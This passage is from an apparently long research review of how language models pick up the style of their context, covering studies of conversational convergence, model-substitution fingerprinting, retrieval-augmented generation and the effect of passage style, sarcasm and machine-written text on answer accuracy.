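The paper's full title adds that tuned models do not show more of this conditional reuse than humans do, which overstates the result. With the number of rules held constant, the odds for five of the eight tuned models were still 18% to 69% higher than for the human replies, and the other three did not differ detectably. The base models' odds were 2.0 to 2.5 times the human odds. Tuning therefore appears to weaken the imitation of sentence structure without removing it. However, the comparison with unrelated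 turns doesn't fully separate grammar from topic, since some constructions tend to occur with particular topics.

### Conversations with real users

A model that completes a film script is doing something quite different from a support assistant. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from when it ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The study scores each side of the conversation separately:

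score = P(reply has the feature | preceding message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If ChatGPT's replies contain a negation 50% of the time overall and 60% of the time after a message with a negation, the score is 0.10 (invented figures). A model that rarely uses quantifiers, whatever the user writes, scores about zero on them, so the measure avoids the problem with shared absences.

In English, ChatGPT's average convergence score for function words was 0.068, compared with 0.035 for its users and 0.020 to 0.036 for pairs of people in two other collections. The gap was much wider for common nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.442, its users 0.141 and the pairs of people 0.103 to 0.132. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages tested, which included Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The scores did not consistently rise or fall during a conversation.

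The noun figure partly reflects topic. Where the resources allowed, Blevins kept only nouns with at least one synonym, so that the model could have used a different word, but the user's word is often the right one. Length may also contribute. Long messages and long replies are both more likely to contain any given class of words, so a model that answers long messages at length would score above zero on many classes without matching the user's style in any other way.

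Even so, these were instruction-tuned models responding to people's requests, which is much closer to the headphones case than completing a dialogue is. However, the models are old and all come from one company.

### Taking over another model's conversation

Unlike these studies, *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) separates style from content by rewriting the context. It concerns a possible fraud in which a reseller of AI services charges for an expensive model but switches to a cheaper one after the opening turns of a conversation. A classifier can often identify which model wrote a text, so a customer might hope to use one to catch the switch. Tian found that the cheaper model is harder to recognise once it has the expensive model's turns in its context.

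The experiments used eight-turn dialogues that began with requests from WildChat. A small model wrote the later user turns in advance, so these turns were not affected by the assistant's style. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four turns. Then a substitute such as the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or an open model like Gemma-3-27B took over. A classifier trained to distinguish 11 models scored the substitute's first reply by the log-odds that the original model had written it.

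Taking over the conversation raised this score by an average of 6.52 logits (units of log-odds) across ten pairs of models, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.93 to 7.11. That multiplies the classifier's odds by nearly 700, but the substitute can still be distinguished from the original. A score of −10, for example, would rise to about −3.5, which is still only a 3% probability that the original model wrote the reply. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine replies, the classifier detected DeepSeek standing in for Sonnet 72% of the time, down from 97% when DeepSeek had written all the earlier turns. For Haiku, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

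Tian then rewrote the original model's four turns in several ways while keeping the user's next request the same.

| Rewriting of the earlier turns | Effect on the substitute's reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna restates them | Removes 2.73 logits of the shift |
| Qwen2.5-7B restates them | Removes 4.33 logits of the shift |
| The substitute restates them in its own style (open models only) | Removes 3.61 logits of the shift |
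| Another model restates them in its style | Moves the reply 1.96 logits towards that other model |

The paper's wording is unclear about whether the first three figures measure the shift that was removed or the shift that remained. Its appendix lists them as contrasts between conditions, which makes them amounts removed. When Tian excluded more of the faulty paraphrases, the figure for the substitute's own style fell from 3.61 to 2.86. Tian treats the lower number as the more cautious estimate, which also supports this reading, because a lower number would be less cautious if it measured the shift that remained.

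By subtraction, about 3.8 logits of the average 6.52-logit shift seem to have survived Luna's paraphrase, and about 2.2 seem to have survived Qwen's. The surviving shift could come from the content or from stylistic features that the paraphrase kept, such as the order of points and the length of the answer. The experiment can't show how much comes from each.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that models imitate style. Removing a model's wording might weaken the shift for many reasons, but in that row the content stayed roughly the same and the reply moved towards the style of the rewritten text. The effect in that row is smaller than the headline figure, and it fell to 1.14 logits when faulty paraphrases were excluded more strictly. Two annotators' judgments implied that between 6% and 18% of the paraphrases had lost important content. Tian also tried to create a cleaner paraphrase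 control by having other models rewrite each turn in either the original's or the substitute's style, but abandoned that design because the rewritten versions differed by at most 1.5 logits, compared with 15 to 24 for the originals.

Formatting also contributed to the shift. Removing the markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists) accounted for 63% of the shift when the substitute was a cheaper model from the same company, but only 23% when it was an open model. Models from the same company may write similar sentences, so layout would make up more of the difference between them.

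Verbatim copying explained almost none of the shift. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences also occurred in the earlier turns, and masking them left the shift unchanged.

The imitation also continued after the first reply. Six turns after the switch, the shift was still 6.24 logits, although by then the context also contained the substitute's own imitative replies. The imitation weakened far more when the user moved on to an unrelated task. The shift was then 1.48 logits, and it was weak for most of the open models.

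Models differed widely in how far they moved. When Tian reversed the roles and had the expensive models take over from open ones, Sonnet moved 3.98 logits towards the earlier model and Sol only 0.21, while open models moved between 6.8 and 12.9. Results from small open models may therefore greatly overstate the effect of the same context on a leading commercial model. Real users' messages produced smaller shifts than scripted ones in two of the four pairs tested. When Mistral took over from OLMo, for example, the shift was 2.35 logits with real messages and 8.06 with scripted ones.

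It is also unclear whether readers would notice the effect, because the classifier learned whatever features separate 11 models, and people may not notice some of them. But a simpler classifier that uses only 43 features of style, such as punctuation and length, found effects in the same direction. Other habits didn't transfer. When Tian asked the substitutes to flip a coin or pick a random number, their answers identified them in every session, before and after the switch.

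### Earlier answers in the context

In an ordinary conversation, a model's context includes its own earlier answers, and any habit in them can carry over into the next one. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call the harmful cases context pollution. They had GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns in 150 WildChat conversations, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check for errors or habits carried over from earlier answers. It flagged 14.3% of the turns.

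Most of these cases were about content. The reply followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction in 39 cases, reused unsuitable code in 30, and repeated a false claim in 27. Only six, under 1% of the turns, fell into the category that covers stylistic habits and long-winded reasoning. But the judge was looking for faults, and keeping the register of the previous answer usually isn't one, so the low number does not conflict with the large shifts that Tian measured.

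To test whether length alone was responsible, Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three largest categories and replaced the earlier answers with equally long passages of Wikipedia or Python code. None of the new replies was flagged. This result is not decisive, because they reran only cases that had already been flagged, and some of those would probably have passed on a second attempt even with the original history. They also did not measure whether the Wikipedia passages made the replies more encyclopaedic, which would have been close to a test of retrieved text. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", so it had treated the passages as its own answers.

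A model's earlier answers also affect the length of its replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary, the median reply became about 25% shorter across four models, and a model acting as judge often preferred the new replies. The models may have imitated the summaries' brevity, but they also had less old material to repeat, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

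### The house style that remains

If models imitated their context completely, they would have no recognisable style of their own after a few hundred words of someone else's prose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested this by giving 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and comparing each continuation with what the human author wrote next. Base models simply continued the text, while instruction-tuned models had a system prompt that told them to keep the same manner and style.

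The texts were scored on six dimensions, each made up of features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both count towards the narrative dimension. Most models preserved the level of narrative well but drifted in the same direction on other dimensions, becoming more informational and less conversational, and spelling out references that the human authors had left readers to infer from the situation. GPT-4.5, continuing a memoir about hope, called it "brave, grounding, life-giving".

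Base models often stayed closer to the original text's style than instruction-tuned ones. The style of the largest Llama 3.1 base model, with 405 billion parameters, drifted about as little as that of the human texts did between their first and second parts. No model did nearly as well in Czech, where the best score, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as poor as the worst scores in English. The paper is a preprint, and its newest models date from 2025.

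Sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses each token, had no systematic effect. This is some evidence that greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not limit a model to one register. GPT-3.5-turbo in its text-completion mode was an exception, matching English texts very well at a temperature of 1 but ranking among the worst at 0.

Models can match a conversation partner's style more closely than a human does and still drift from the style of a text they are continuing, because the two comparisons use different human baselines. In the dialogues, the model is compared with a second person who has their own habits, while in the benchmark it is compared with the person who wrote the first 500 words. Most models seem to imitate the context more closely than another speaker would but less closely than its own author would. This is only a rough picture because the two lines of research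 measure different features.

### What these contexts have in common

In all of these experiments, it was at least reasonable for the model to match the style of its context. In the benchmark, the instruction-tuned models were told to keep the style. A reply in a radio interview should sound like part of a radio interview. In Tian's dialogues, the earlier turns were in the assistant's role, so a consistent assistant would continue in the same style.

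A model may imitate a returns policy in its prompt less than it imitates the assistant's earlier replies, because the assistant did not write the policy. In the dialogue experiments, models matched the speaker whose part they had taken more than the other speaker. The customer also has not asked for more policy text, and the drop from 6.52 to 1.48 logits when the task changed suggests that style carries over less when the new answer does a different job from the text before it.

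In the WildChat data, by contrast, ChatGPT matched the style of its users' messages more closely than people match one another's, even though it did not write those messages either. But this may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer an assistant that picks up the user's way of speaking. They have little reason to reward one that picks up the style of a retrieved document, such as a returns policy.

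## Does the imitation extend to retrieved documents?

The most direct test would compare answers based on the original retrieved passages with answers based on paraphrases of them, keeping the style instruction fixed. No such experiment seems to have been published. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from attempts to make models write like a particular author, and from a study of how medical papers affect answers about COVID-19. It suggests that retrieved text changes the wording of answers, but doesn't show how much of that change is stylistic.

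A few papers come close to addressing this question. *TA-RAG* (2026), which uses community healthcare and peer support as its example, cites earlier work in stating that retrieval largely determines the tone of a response and weakens instructions such as "be empathetic". Its explanation, that the documents influence the model before it parses the system instructions, is doubtful because a model processes the entire prompt before it writes anything, and the system prompt usually comes first.

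*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) used passages with the same information in different styles, but asked models which passage their answer came from. Its prompt also asked for a short answer, which leaves almost no style to measure. Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite retrieved documents in a style suited to the question. They chose training examples for correct answers and intact facts, not for the style of the answers.

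### Predicting an author's next words

The main evidence against imitation comes from a study of fiction. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) held out five stories by each of 50 authors from WritingPrompts, a public collection of short stories, and measured how well Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted the last 100 characters of each held-out story.

Deng compared three ways of giving the model the author's other stories. The first retrieved the five most relevant excerpts and put them in the prompt, and the second put all of the stories there. The third trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the stories and left the rest of the model unchanged.

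| What the model had | Log-likelihood per token | Gain | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the author's other stories | −3.455 | | |
| Five retrieved excerpts | −3.395 | +0.060 | 6% higher |
| The full history in the prompt | −3.379 | +0.076 | 8% higher |
| An adapter trained on the stories | −2.982 | +0.473 | 60% higher |

The last column follows from the gains, since e^0.060 ≈ 1.06 and e^0.473 ≈ 1.60. The adapter beat retrieval for all 50 authors and in 240 of the 250 stories. Deng concludes that training on an author's writing shifts the model's distribution and that retrieval does not.

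That conclusion is too strong. A gain of 0.060 nats per token is small, but the scored endings were typically about 22 tokens long, so retrieval made a typical ending about 3.7 times as probable (22 × 0.060 ≈ 1.3 nats). Deng's confidence interval is for the adapter's lead over retrieval, so it doesn't show that retrieval had no effect.

Putting the full history in the prompt barely helped more than five excerpts did, so retrieval is not obviously to blame. Deng suggests that small models make poor use of style in their context, or that 22 tokens are too few to detect the benefit. Either way, this model seems limited in how much it could gain from any text in the prompt, at least on this test.

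The baseline may also be stronger than it looks. Deng masked only the last 100 characters, which implies that the model had the rest of the story in its prompt in every condition. If so, even the "no history" condition included the most relevant available sample of the author's style, and the retrieved excerpts could add only what that sample lacked.

The adapter's lead also disappeared on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter gained only 0.041 nats over the baseline, and its lead over retrieval was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.016 to 0.021. By subtraction, retrieval gained about 0.038, while the full history gained 0.041, so all three methods worked about equally well. If retrieval cannot shift the distribution, neither could the adapter on this model. Deng accepts that the adapter's advantage may depend on the model and the training recipe.

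Why did the adapter do so much better on Qwen? Deng offers three possible reasons. Llama predicted the stories better to begin with, so it had less room to improve; it had gone through heavier instruction tuning; and Deng had tuned the recipe on Qwen. There is a fourth possibility. Training an assistant model on dozens of stories should make it better at predicting fiction in general, as well as fiction by that author. None of the conditions used an adapter trained on somebody else's stories, so the experiment can't separate the two. (The exact figures for Qwen also need some caution, because the paper gives its baseline as −3.46 in one place and −3.21 in another.)

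A more basic limitation for this question is that the test doesn't measure register. A method scores well only if the model predicts one author's exact words. WritingPrompts authors mostly write third-person fiction in a similar register, so the retrieved stories introduced little change in register. Deng argues that this makes the test hard and that the adapter would probably show a larger advantage on more personal writing. But the same could be true of retrieval. A returns policy differs in register from a customer chat far more than one short story differs from another.

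The difference also looks smaller in finished text. Deng had the model write endings with the adapter and with retrieval, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which was closer to the author's own ending. Sonnet chose the adapter in 59.8% of 750 comparisons, counting ties as half. That is a modest lead, given that the adapter improved log-likelihood eight times as much as retrieval did. Excluding ties, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the adapter 67.5% of the time and Amazon's Nova Premier chose it 45.9% of the time. Deng, the only human judge, preferred the adapter in 23 of 29 comparisons, excluding ties, but Sonnet split evenly on the same set of endings.

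### Retrieving samples in order to imitate them

Other researchers retrieve a person's writing because they want the model to imitate it. LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard test of personalisation. By Deng's account, it has seven tasks, including writing headlines, email subjects and paraphrased tweets for a particular user. It scores written outputs by their word overlap with what the user wrote. Deng lists a successor, LongLaMP, among benchmarks with the same basic design. A model can score well on word overlap by getting the content right in the wrong style, so LaMP scores do not establish whether the model imitates the style of the retrieved samples.

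Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, measured style more directly. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, five writing samples by an ordinary person and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked them to write that text in the person's style. The 400 writers came from collections of news articles, emails at the energy company Enron, blogs and Reddit posts.

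The summary fixed the content, so the researchers could compare each result with a real text that made the same points. They used classifiers trained to recognise authors, a profile of each author's stylistic features, and a commercial detector of AI text. On human writing, the classifiers that judged whether two texts had the same author were right 88% to 91% of the time.

The models could partly imitate an author's style in news and email but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Their output often fell back on a generic tone, and the detector could still easily identify it as machine-written. More samples helped only a little. The samples were chosen at random from the author's work rather than retrieved by a search, and the models are now old.

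Bhandari (2026) is more optimistic in *Content Style Transfer Using RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation)*, a master's thesis at the University of Freiburg. The thesis describes a system that writes an email from a short note about its content. The system retrieves the sender's past emails on similar subjects and latest emails to the same recipient, and adds a list of the adverbs, adjectives and verbs the sender uses most.

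Bhandari tested the system by having a model summarise 1,000 Enron emails in neutral language and then recreate them with and without retrieval. Another model rated how closely each result matched the original's style. In one of the original emails, an employee named Vince agreed to a meeting in two curt sentences. The version recreated without retrieval opened with "Dear Steve" and closed with "Best regards, Vince Kaminski", while the version with retrieval opened with "Steve" and closed with "Vince", as the original had. Bhandari also ran a blind user study and concludes that retrieval is a robust way to transfer style.

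These two results are compatible. Greetings and sign-offs are easy to copy from old emails, and a judge comparing two short emails will notice them at once. A classifier trained to tell 150 Enron employees apart also needs subtler habits, which models may reproduce less well. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has scored both sets of emails with the same measure. Bhandari's system also supplies three kinds of material together, so its overall result cannot isolate the effect of the emails retrieved for their subject, the closest equivalent to a returns policy.

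Bhandari also found that the model copied content from the retrieved emails, which were meant to supply only the style. One original email only asked a colleague to send something to the entire group, but the recreated version promised to remind the group to leave the conference rooms in order after meetings. The headphones case is the reverse, because the operator wants the facts of the policy without its style. A model that has trouble separating facts from style in one case may also have trouble in the other.

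Both studies, though, asked models to imitate the samples, while the shop's assistant is told not to. The results therefore indicate how well models can imitate samples when asked, but not how much they do so without being asked.

### Wording and framing from medical papers

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, used a setup closer to an ordinary retrieval system. Their corpus was about 1,100 research articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, 116 of which promoted controversial treatments such as hydroxychloroquine. They identified pairs of words that tended to occur near each other and used factor analysis to group them into three dimensions, each with two opposite poles. They interpreted each pole as an ideological discourse and kept the five most extreme articles for it.

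Four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5) then answered questions related to each pole, with and without retrieval from its articles. The researchers compared the answers with those articles using two separate measures, embeddings, which mainly reflect meaning, and weighted word counts.

Retrieval made the answers more similar to the articles on both measures. At a sampling temperature of 0.5 and with the ordinary prompt, embedding similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.82 on average, and word-count similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.80. The embedding results differ a lot between poles, as these averages over the four models show.

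| Discourse, as the researchers describe it | Typical word pairs | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of controversial drugs | ventilation + mechanical | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Psychological effects of the pandemic | anxiety + depression | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Research ethics in publication | translation + omissions | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Comparisons that favour questionable drugs | hydroxychloroquine + azithromycin | 0.78 | 0.84 |
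| Promotion of repurposed drugs | hydroxychloroquine + alone | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Critical evaluation and open science | online + supplementary | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The two poles with the smallest gains both contain word pairs that look like journal boilerplate (disclaimers and notes about extra files), such as "translation + omissions", "reliability + warrant" and "online + supplementary". The questions for the first of these poles were about topics such as how countries had handled the pandemic. A search for passages on that subject would probably skip the boilerplate, so it may never have reached the prompt. The answers moved most where the articles' typical words also belonged to the topic of the questions.

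The study is better evidence that models pick up content and vocabulary from retrieved documents than that they pick up style, because an answer about hydroxychloroquine will resemble an article about hydroxychloroquine however it is written. The prompts made this resemblance more likely by requiring the models to use only the retrieved text when they had it and their own knowledge when they didn't. The study also had no paraphrase control.

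Giving the models a description of a discourse and a list of its vocabulary, but no articles, lowered the average embedding similarity from 0.77 to 0.73. The models apparently needed the articles themselves to resemble them as closely. In a separate test, telling GPT-4o-mini to stay strictly neutral made its answers less similar to the articles, with the largest drop in the word-count measure and the smallest in the embedding measure. A model can evidently change its wording on request more easily than the substance of its answer. But neutrality partly concerns substance, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of an instruction about tone.

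The paper's main finding about temperature deserves less weight. With retrieval and the ordinary prompt, the embedding similarity averaged over the models and poles rose only from 0.82 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.83 at 0.9. Salari and colleagues also report that, without retrieval, similarity jumped at a temperature of 0.3 and then fell again, which they attribute to a modest amount of randomness. But at that temperature, three of the four models have almost identical scores with and without retrieval. On the first pole, for example, Qwen2.5 scores 0.901 without retrieval and 0.902 with it, while its scores without retrieval at the other temperatures are between 0.80 and 0.82. The most likely explanation is that results from the retrieval condition ended up in the wrong column.

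None of these measures distinguishes copying from imitation. Word counts ignore order, so a sentence pasted from an article scores the same as a new sentence made of the same words. Counting the sequences of consecutive words that an answer shares with a passage would separate the two. It would be worth operators doing this on their own transcripts before any subtler analysis of style, because copied clauses and a generally formal tone need different remedies.

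### Why conversation turns might have more influence

In the dialogue experiments, Tian found a shift of 6.52 logits towards the style of an earlier model, while Deng found a gain of 0.060 nats from retrieval. These results may not conflict, because Tian's figure is for an entire reply and Deng's is for one token. Over a 300-token reply, Deng's gain would add up to 18 nats, while Tian's shift, spread evenly, would be about 0.02 logits per token. Whether each effect looks strong or weak therefore depends partly on the units. This doesn't prove that retrieval has the larger effect, because a classifier's log-odds and a model's own probabilities are different quantities.

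The experiments also used different baselines. Tian compared replies written after another model's turns with replies written after the model's own. In Deng's experiment, the model probably had the author's prose in its prompt every time, so the comparison was between less and more of one style rather than between two styles. The effect should therefore be smaller in Deng's experiment.

Another, more speculative explanation is that models pick up a genre more easily than an individual's habits. This would fit the better results for news and email in Wang and colleagues' tests, since both have strong conventions, and Deng's small gains among writers who share a genre. Legal prose has very strong conventions too, so if this explanation is right, a returns policy may affect an answer's style more than the experiments on individual authors suggest.

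The role of the text may also matter, since the assistant wrote the earlier turns but not the returns policy. Model size seems a weaker explanation. Deng suggests that small models make little use of style in their context, but in the dialogues Blevins and colleagues studied, even models with 1 billion parameters usually matched the preceding turn's function words better than chance.

Researchers could test whether a text's role affects imitation by giving a model the same legal text in two separate conversations, once as an earlier assistant reply and once as a retrieved passage, then asking the same question and scoring both answers for formality. If the answer were much more formal when the text appeared as an assistant reply, that would mean the results from dialogues overstate the risk that models imitate retrieved documents.

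## Does a passage's style affect whether the model relies on it?

A passage's style can change the content of an answer as well as its wording. For example, the shop's assistant might repeat the wrong 30-day limit from the chatty forum post instead of giving the 60-day limit from the policy.

Rewording a passage affects whether a model finds a fact in it. Researchers disagree about whether style also affects which of two conflicting passages a model follows. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues studied the style of the user's query rather than the passage, and found in *Out of Style* (2025) that informal or misspelt queries also lower accuracy.

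### One passage in thirteen versions

In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models with one question and one passage per prompt. They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They chose the questions so that Mistral-7B, one of the two small open models in the main test, could answer half of them without a passage.

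They then rewrote the passages in thirteen ways:

- Style: simple or complex prose
- Source: a paraphrase by Llama-3.1-70B, or by the model that would answer the question
- Sentence order: reversed, random or chosen by a language model
- Format: JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown
- Metadata: an added date or web address

The complex version had long sentences, advanced vocabulary and an authoritative tone, so it comes closest to the register of a returns policy.

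Each rewrite had to keep the meaning. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each version followed from the other, and kept only the pairs that passed in both directions. Checking only one direction could miss lost details. For example, a version stating only that the shop chooses between repair, replacement and refund would follow from the full policy, but the full policy would not follow from it because it omits the 60 days. If the original passage contained the right answer, the rewrite also had to keep it word for word. For the style rewrites, 79,203 of the 100,000 pairs passed.

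The models were prompted to extract an answer of at most five tokens. Answers this short leave almost no room for style convergence, so the test measures only whether they are correct.

### Steady averages and changed answers

Average accuracy can hide much of the effect of style. Suppose the shop tests its assistant on five questions, once with the legal version of the policy and once with a plain-English version. The results are invented.

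| Question | Legal version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to report a fault? | Right | Right |
| Can I insist on a refund? | Wrong | Right |
| Does the policy cover misuse? | Right | Wrong |
| Who chooses between repair and refund? | Right | Right |
| When does the 60-day period start? | Wrong | Wrong |

The assistant gets three of the five questions right with either version, so its accuracy stays at 60%. But two answers change, and the customer who asked about misuse now gets a wrong answer.

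Yang and colleagues therefore scored each pair of answers separately. The win rate is the share that go from wrong to right (here 20%), the lose rate is the share that go from right to wrong (also 20%), and the robustness rate is the share whose correctness doesn't change (60%). Accuracy changes by the win rate minus the lose rate, so it stays the same whenever the two are equal, however large they are. The robustness rate includes answers that are wrong both times, so a high rate doesn't always mean a model did well. On passages that did not contain the answer, the models had robustness rates above 91%, mainly because they were wrong with both versions.

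These results are for passages that contained the answer, on questions the model could also answer on its own. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Rewrite | Mistral-7B: robust | Lose | Win | Llama-3.1-8B: robust | Lose | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 85.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 83.0 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Complex | 87.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 85.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3.1-70B | 87.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 86.4 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
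| Random sentence order | 91.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| JSON | 88.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 88.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| HTML | 87.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 84.5 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| YAML | 90.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 89.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Markdown | 92.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 92.2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Added date (before the model's training cutoff) | 94.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 95.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Simplifying the passages changed whether Mistral was right in 15% of cases, but its accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.4%. Robustness rates were similar for questions the models could not answer unaided (for Mistral, 83% with simple passages and 86% with complex ones), so already knowing the answer did little to make the models more robust.

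Register may matter less than these figures suggest. For the paraphrase in the third row, Llama-3.1-70B was told to reword the Wikipedia passage but keep its tone. This changed nearly as many answers as the complex version, which was in formal academic prose. The simplified version changed about three more answers in a hundred than the paraphrase did.

Changing the format shifted accuracy in a clearer direction. HTML lowered Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 55.8%, while Markdown raised it to 67.0%. Some of the changes in every row are probably due to chance, since the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.1. Even adding a date, which was irrelevant to nearly all the questions, changed 4% to 5% of answers.

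The evidence from unedited text is more limited. For each question, Yang and colleagues ranked Wikipedia passages by how probable each made the right answer, then compared the highest-ranked passages with the lowest-ranked. The two sets differed significantly in readability for Mistral (p = 0.00001) but not for Llama (p = 0.17), although Yang and colleagues report that every feature they tested differed.

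### Larger models and extra training

Yang and colleagues also built a smaller, harder test from pairs on which both small models' answers had switched between right and wrong. Larger models did better on it but still changed some answers. On the style rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 had a robustness rate of 96.5% and Qwen2.5-72B had 78.5%. GPT-4o's rate fell to 89% when the passage carried a Twitter address. Because these pairs were selected for changing the small models' answers, the rates can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often answers change in ordinary use.

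Longer reasoning did not help with style. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason before answering, scored 84.5% on the style rewrites. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 78.5% to 74.0% when it wrote notes on the passage first.

The harder test also gives a rough check on whether the earlier changes were due to chance. Only 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the style pairs were robust on this test, so about nine in ten of the earlier changes seem to have recurred. For the metadata pairs, 94% were robust. If Yang and colleagues chose those pairs in the same way, most of the changes that metadata appeared to cause in the main test were due to chance.

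As a remedy, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 examples built from cases where the answer had changed. Each example paired the right answer with either the original passage or its rewrite. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to produce the right answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer that answer to the wrong one.

| Robustness rate of Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
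|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Wikipedia test, style | 10.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Hard Wikipedia test, format | 24.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Open-web test, style | 87.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Open-web test, format | 90.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |

The jump from 10% to 96.5% is so large mainly because the test consisted of cases the model had failed. The open-web test, which used trivia questions and pages from Bing, is a better guide to what an operator could expect. It had about 200 style pairs, so fine-tuning improved the result by roughly two pairs and DPO by 14. The training rewards correct answers, so there is no reason to expect it to make those answers sound less like the passage.

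To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues measured the models' attention from the end of the question to the answer in the passage. This attention changed more in pairs where the correctness of the model's answer changed than in other pairs, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Attention fell by about 6% in pairs that went from right to wrong and by about 5% in pairs where correctness did not change, so reduced attention does little to explain the errors.

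### Sarcastic passages

A rewrite can keep a passage's facts but make them easier to misread. For example, "Oh, wonderful, a whole sixty days" gives the right period, but a reader who misses the sarcasm may think the writer is pleased with it.

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) call the problem of interpreting such passages "Reading with Intent". They had five language models rewrite Wikipedia passages in eleven tones, including anger, envy, excitement and sarcasm, but tested only how sarcasm affected answers. Four models (Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-8B and Mistral-Large) answered questions from Natural Questions with ten passages in the prompt.

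The researchers also wrote a prompt that labelled each passage as sarcastic or not and told the model to consider the intent behind it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models when every label was correct.

| Passages in the prompt | Ordinary prompt | Intent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| All sarcastic, facts unchanged | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| Some sarcastic, with false ones placed before true neutral ones | 42.7% | 44.1% |
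| Whatever the search returns after false sarcastic passages join the collection | 43.4% | 44.9% |

Sarcasm by itself lowered performance by only 0.4 percentage points. False sarcastic passages lowered it by about four, but the experiment had no false passages in a neutral tone, so it can't show whether sarcasm affected how persuasive the false claims were.

Much of the drop in accuracy depended on where the false sarcastic passages were placed, at least for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy was 45.6% with neutral passages, 41.4% when the false sarcastic passages came before the correct ones, and 45.5% when they came after.

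The intent prompt's effect varied widely between models, which is not visible in the averages. With false passages placed first, the prompt raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy by 6.8 points. It lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy in all four conditions, by 2.0 to 3.3 points, although the paper's text reports an improvement for that model. The two Mistral models barely changed. The smaller Llama model also gained 3.4 points on neutral passages, which contained no sarcasm, so the prompt may have helped it read more carefully in general. In a separate test on that model, most of the gain came from the instruction to consider intent, and the labels alone added much less.

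Reichman and colleagues also report that sarcastic passages made up 4.5% of the collection but 10% to 16% of the top results returned by search programs. This is weak evidence that search favours sarcasm, because the researchers made the sarcastic passages by rewriting ones that already ranked in the top 200 for the test questions. Rewrites in any tone would probably have ranked well.

The most direct remedy is to rewrite sarcastic passages as neutral text before the model reads them. In a follow-up paper, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that this raised accuracy by 2.8 points when the passages were factually correct and made almost no difference when false passages were present.

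### The dispute over machine-written passages

When two passages contradict each other, the model has to follow one of them. Many web pages now contain text written by language models, which tends to be fluent, so a preference for such text would matter even if nobody meant to deceive.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found that models relied much more on generated passages than on retrieved ones. They paired the top Wikipedia passage for each question with a passage of similar length that a language model wrote in response to it. They kept only the cases where the two passages led to different answers and exactly one was right. On Natural Questions, when the Wikipedia passage held the right answer, GPT-4 gave that answer 18% of the time, GPT-3.5 15%, and two small Llama 2 models 19% and 22%. When the generated passage held the right answer, the four models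 gave it 71% to 92% of the time.

The models were not simply repeating the answers they would have given without the passages. When GPT-3.5's own answer differed from those in both passages, it gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the Wikipedia passage's answer 13% and its own answer 1%.

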